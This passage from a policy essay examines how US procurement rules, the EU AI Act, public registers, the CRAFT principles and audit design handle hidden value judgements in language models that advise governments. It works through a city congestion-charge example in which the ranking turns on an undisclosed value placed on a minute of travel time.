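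The third and fourth steps have to happen before the supplier withdraws the model, because an auditor can't rerun it afterwards. Internal tools come last because they need the most access and have helped least in tests on ordinary behaviour. The council can't learn from any of these steps which weights are right.

### American purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models built in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers don't intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them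 or can readily see them.

Truth-seeking mainly concerns errors. Neutrality covers value judgements, which is unusual for a rule of this kind, but only those a developer put in on purpose. It therefore misses default priorities that nobody chose. The exception for users is also wide. In the humanities grants case, officials supplied the slant in their question, so a model that fully complied with the rules could still have flagged the same grants.

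The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned the order into instructions for buyers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

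None of these has to include a trade-off. An agency may ask for more information, but it won't get it without asking. It may request the methods and results of bias tests, any changes a reseller made, and the system prompt, particularly instructions for cases where information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". That last phrase comes close to describing a contested decision.

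OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose "model weights", the internal numbers that training adjusts. These are not directly related to the weights on travel time or air quality. Even if a vendor published all of them, no one could tell from them how much value the model places on a minute of travel time. Permission to run a few hundred test questions is more useful for finding that out.

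The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 working on a standard contract clause for AI. Its June draft still required "unbiased AI principles" but dropped an earlier reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. The draft also exempted contractors from disclosing trade secrets, source code or model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

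The final version took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that this version removed most of the neutrality language. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term critics say has no clear meaning, and may suspend a model at any time.

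A contractor must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or reduces the model's performance or truthfulness. Suppose an update lowers the value a model places on a minute from $67 to $24. The bus lanes would then replace the charge in first place, yet the contractor could reasonably conclude that none of these changes had occurred.

The clause does help with records. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a model that searches for documents or works in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. The summary needn't explain the model's internal reasoning, which is sensible because such explanations are unreliable. A list of the documents the model found would be more useful, because a reviewer could see that the tenants' report was missing.

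The government owns the data that go into the system and the outputs that come back, but it doesn't automatically own everything else a reviewer would want. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the definition of outputs leaves out metadata and logs, so an agency that wants logs for a review file should require them in the contract.

### The EU AI Act

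The European Union's AI Act applies in stages, and since 2 August 2026 it has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark, with extra time for older systems. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules let a citizen know that a machine wrote the reply, but they don't help an official who opened the chatbot deliberately and so already knows this.

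Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content. An auditor could use it to see whose writing a model learned from, but not which priorities the model acquired.

The stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A law passed in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, education, policing, migration and the courts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers will have to explain a system's purpose, accuracy and limits to the organisations that use it, and design the system so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it.

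These duties probably would not apply to a model that advises a council on a congestion charge, because the high-risk list covers road traffic systems only when they serve as safety components.

Even where the duties apply, they mostly concern errors, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. A human overseer may reject a recommendation because of its values, but the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the overseer what those values are. Some public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) points out that this assessment must identify the groups affected, the risks to them and the remedies, but that involving those groups is encouraged only "where appropriate".

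The Act's right to an explanation goes a little further. Someone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. A court could read that to include the threshold at which a score counts against someone, and setting that threshold is a value judgement. But the right only covers individual decisions, so a tenant who loses $120 a year under a general charge couldn't use it to learn why the city chose the plan.

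### Registers and information requests

Several governments publish registers of the AI tools they use. Canada's covers 400 uses across federal institutions. Britain asks public bodies to describe each tool's owner, purpose, data and risks, and who is accountable for it. A well-written entry could reveal a doubtful proxy or a purpose that residents dispute. However, registers describe tools, not the individual recommendations they produce. AlgorithmWatch found that the British, German and Swiss registers give only limited information about how a tool may influence decisions.

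Information requests can reveal more, but they often fail. *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

Sometimes the agency doesn't have the information either. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 American agencies for records about six predictive programs. Only Allegheny County could supply both the formula and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would judge its success. An information law only gives access to records that exist, so agencies must first have a duty to create the file.

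### The CRAFT principles

The most direct guidance on language models in policymaking is the voluntary CRAFT principles, set out by Fourie and colleagues in July 2026. Under them, officials should decide what to use a model for (control), check its output against original sources (rigour), name a person who answers for the work (accountability), correct for groups and views that the model under-represents (fairness), and disclose where they used it (transparency).

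CRAFT suits contested decisions better than a rule that only targets errors. Fourie and colleagues assume that no part of handling policy information is neutral, and their fairness principle covers ideas and perspectives as well as groups. They also want fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from polishing language to contributing substance.

But CRAFT doesn't require officials to state trade-offs. Fourie and colleagues disclose that an AI model helped gather and synthesise sources, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit. An official could satisfy all five principles by attaching a similar note to the transport briefing, checking every figure, adding evidence from tenants and signing it, without telling the council that the advice was based on valuing a minute at $67. The control principle is already a warning against accepting a provider's default model, data and infrastructure.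 Extending it slightly to cover default priorities would close the gap.

### Buying a system as making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies make policy when they buy software that learns from data, because its design settles questions that officials used to decide. Agencies nevertheless follow procurement rules, which protect goals such as a good price and fair bidding, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. When an agency makes policy openly, it normally has to give reasons, keep a record and hear from the public.

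Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a trial. A man named Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of it in his sentencing. Wisconsin said that the program compared each offender with others of the same sex. If women reoffend less often than men, a woman may look high-risk among women but average among everyone, so the choice of comparison group could affect a sentence. Yet the state's highest court decided the case without any court having established how COMPAS used gender. In 2017 the federal government cited that uncertainty as a reason for the US Supreme Court not to hear the case. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had apparently left the choice to the vendor.

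They would apply American administrative law, under which courts can overturn "arbitrary and capricious" agency decisions. An agency would have to justify the important design choices publicly and with expert advice. They also want "contestable design", which exposes the values built into a system and lets people keep questioning them. In the city, this could be a screen that shows the three weights beside the ranking and lets council members change them.

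Mulligan and Bamberger's concern is with design choices that settle a question of values or restrict what the agency can decide later. Agencies therefore wouldn't have to delay every software licence for a public consultation, which would be absurd. A harder problem than delay is that general-purpose chatbots don't fit the argument as neatly as COMPAS does. A city that buys one acquires a set of default priorities, but much of the policy enters later, when an official types a question, and good procedures at the time of purchase can't catch that.

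The contract gives a city its greatest leverage over an AI supplier. To help catch hidden value judgements, the city can use it to demand notice before any model change, saved logs and the right to run its own tests. Henderson and Scrimgeour also recommend a right to move a model to another provider, since a city that can't leave its supplier has little power to enforce the other terms.

In a follow-up, *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) praise the Biden administration for practices that revealed the normative assumptions in AI systems and involved the public throughout a system's life. (Mulligan held a senior White House technology post in that administration, so the assessment isn't detached.) But guidance from a president's office is easy to undo. The Department of Energy (2026) notes that two memos of April 2025 replaced the previous administration's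 guidance on acquiring AI, and OMB's neutrality guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. A city that wants a lasting duty to keep review files should put it in an ordinance.

### Neutrality or disclosure

Defenders of a neutrality rule can fairly say that disclosure alone leaves a slanted tool in use. The executive order cites a model that changed the race or sex of Popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images. It attributes these changes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Publishing those priorities wouldn't have made the pictures accurate. Disclosure may also do little to protect people, since noticing the bias hardly helped participants in Fisher's budget experiment.

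Critics reply that somebody has to define neutrality, and that the definition will reflect an ideology. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the administration assumes well-designed AI produces neutral truth, and so treats efforts to correct unequal results as political interference. The order's wording gives this some support, because it counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, although how far either explains a particular inequality is partly a question of evidence. A model that reported such evidence accurately could meet the truth-seeking requirement and still look ideological to a hostile examiner.

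A vague standard also gives whoever enforces it a lot of power. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations warned that the government could apply its own benchmarks to undefined terms and press developers to change their models to suit an administration. GSA has since dropped much of the language they opposed. But contractors must still supply documents related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

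For contested decisions, the critics have the better argument about weights, because a duty to be neutral doesn't determine whether a developer should value a minute at $24 or $67. But the duty can sensibly govern how a model treats people. A council can test whether a model reaches the same verdict on the same evidence for a left-wing and a right-wing office, whether it applies the weights it is given, and whether its supplier has instructed it to favour anyone. If the model fails any of these tests, the council has a good reason to stop using it, whatever the supplier disclosed.

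Where no neutral answer exists, the model's priority must be disclosed in a form the council can use. A recommendation such as "Choose the charge if a minute is worth more than about $49" lets members replace that priority with their own. The order permits this kind of disclosure. It allows ideological judgements that users can readily see, and it lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt or test results. However, those documents may go to a purchasing office and never reach the official who types the question, let alone the council.

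### When an audit hides the choice

Suppose an auditor finds that the city's system makes accurate forecasts, that its errors are no larger in poor districts than in rich ones, and that it treats both parties alike. The mayor announces that the congestion charge has passed an independent audit. The audit's findings are all true, but the auditor never examined the figure of $67 a minute that made the charge rank first. Residents who object to the charge now seem to be disputing an expert finding.

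Somebody makes a political choice about what a system should aim for, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor checks how well the system meets that target. The audit then gives the political choice authority in the eyes of the public. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", though they don't claim that auditors intend it. Mulligan and Bamberger similarly worry that compliance programmes can make a company's actions look legitimate while doing little for the public values at stake.

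Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest the result. The first question includes asking what would happen without AI. They expect the objection that auditors shouldn't make policy, and they agree with it. An auditor can report that the advice is based on a value of $67 per minute and that nobody on the council chose this figure, without saying what it should be.

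The audit's design can make it harder to pass off a value judgement as a technical finding. The supplier shouldn't set the benchmark or select the evidence, and a major change to the model should trigger a new audit. The first page of the report should state the trade-off, the point at which the recommendation changes, and the questions the auditor didn't examine. It should also have a signature line for the elected official who adopts the trade-off. If that line is blank, the mayor can't easily claim that the audit settled the matter.

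Suppliers sometimes have trade secrets to protect, and Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest putting these in a confidential annex with a meaningful public summary. That summary should include the value assigned to a minute.
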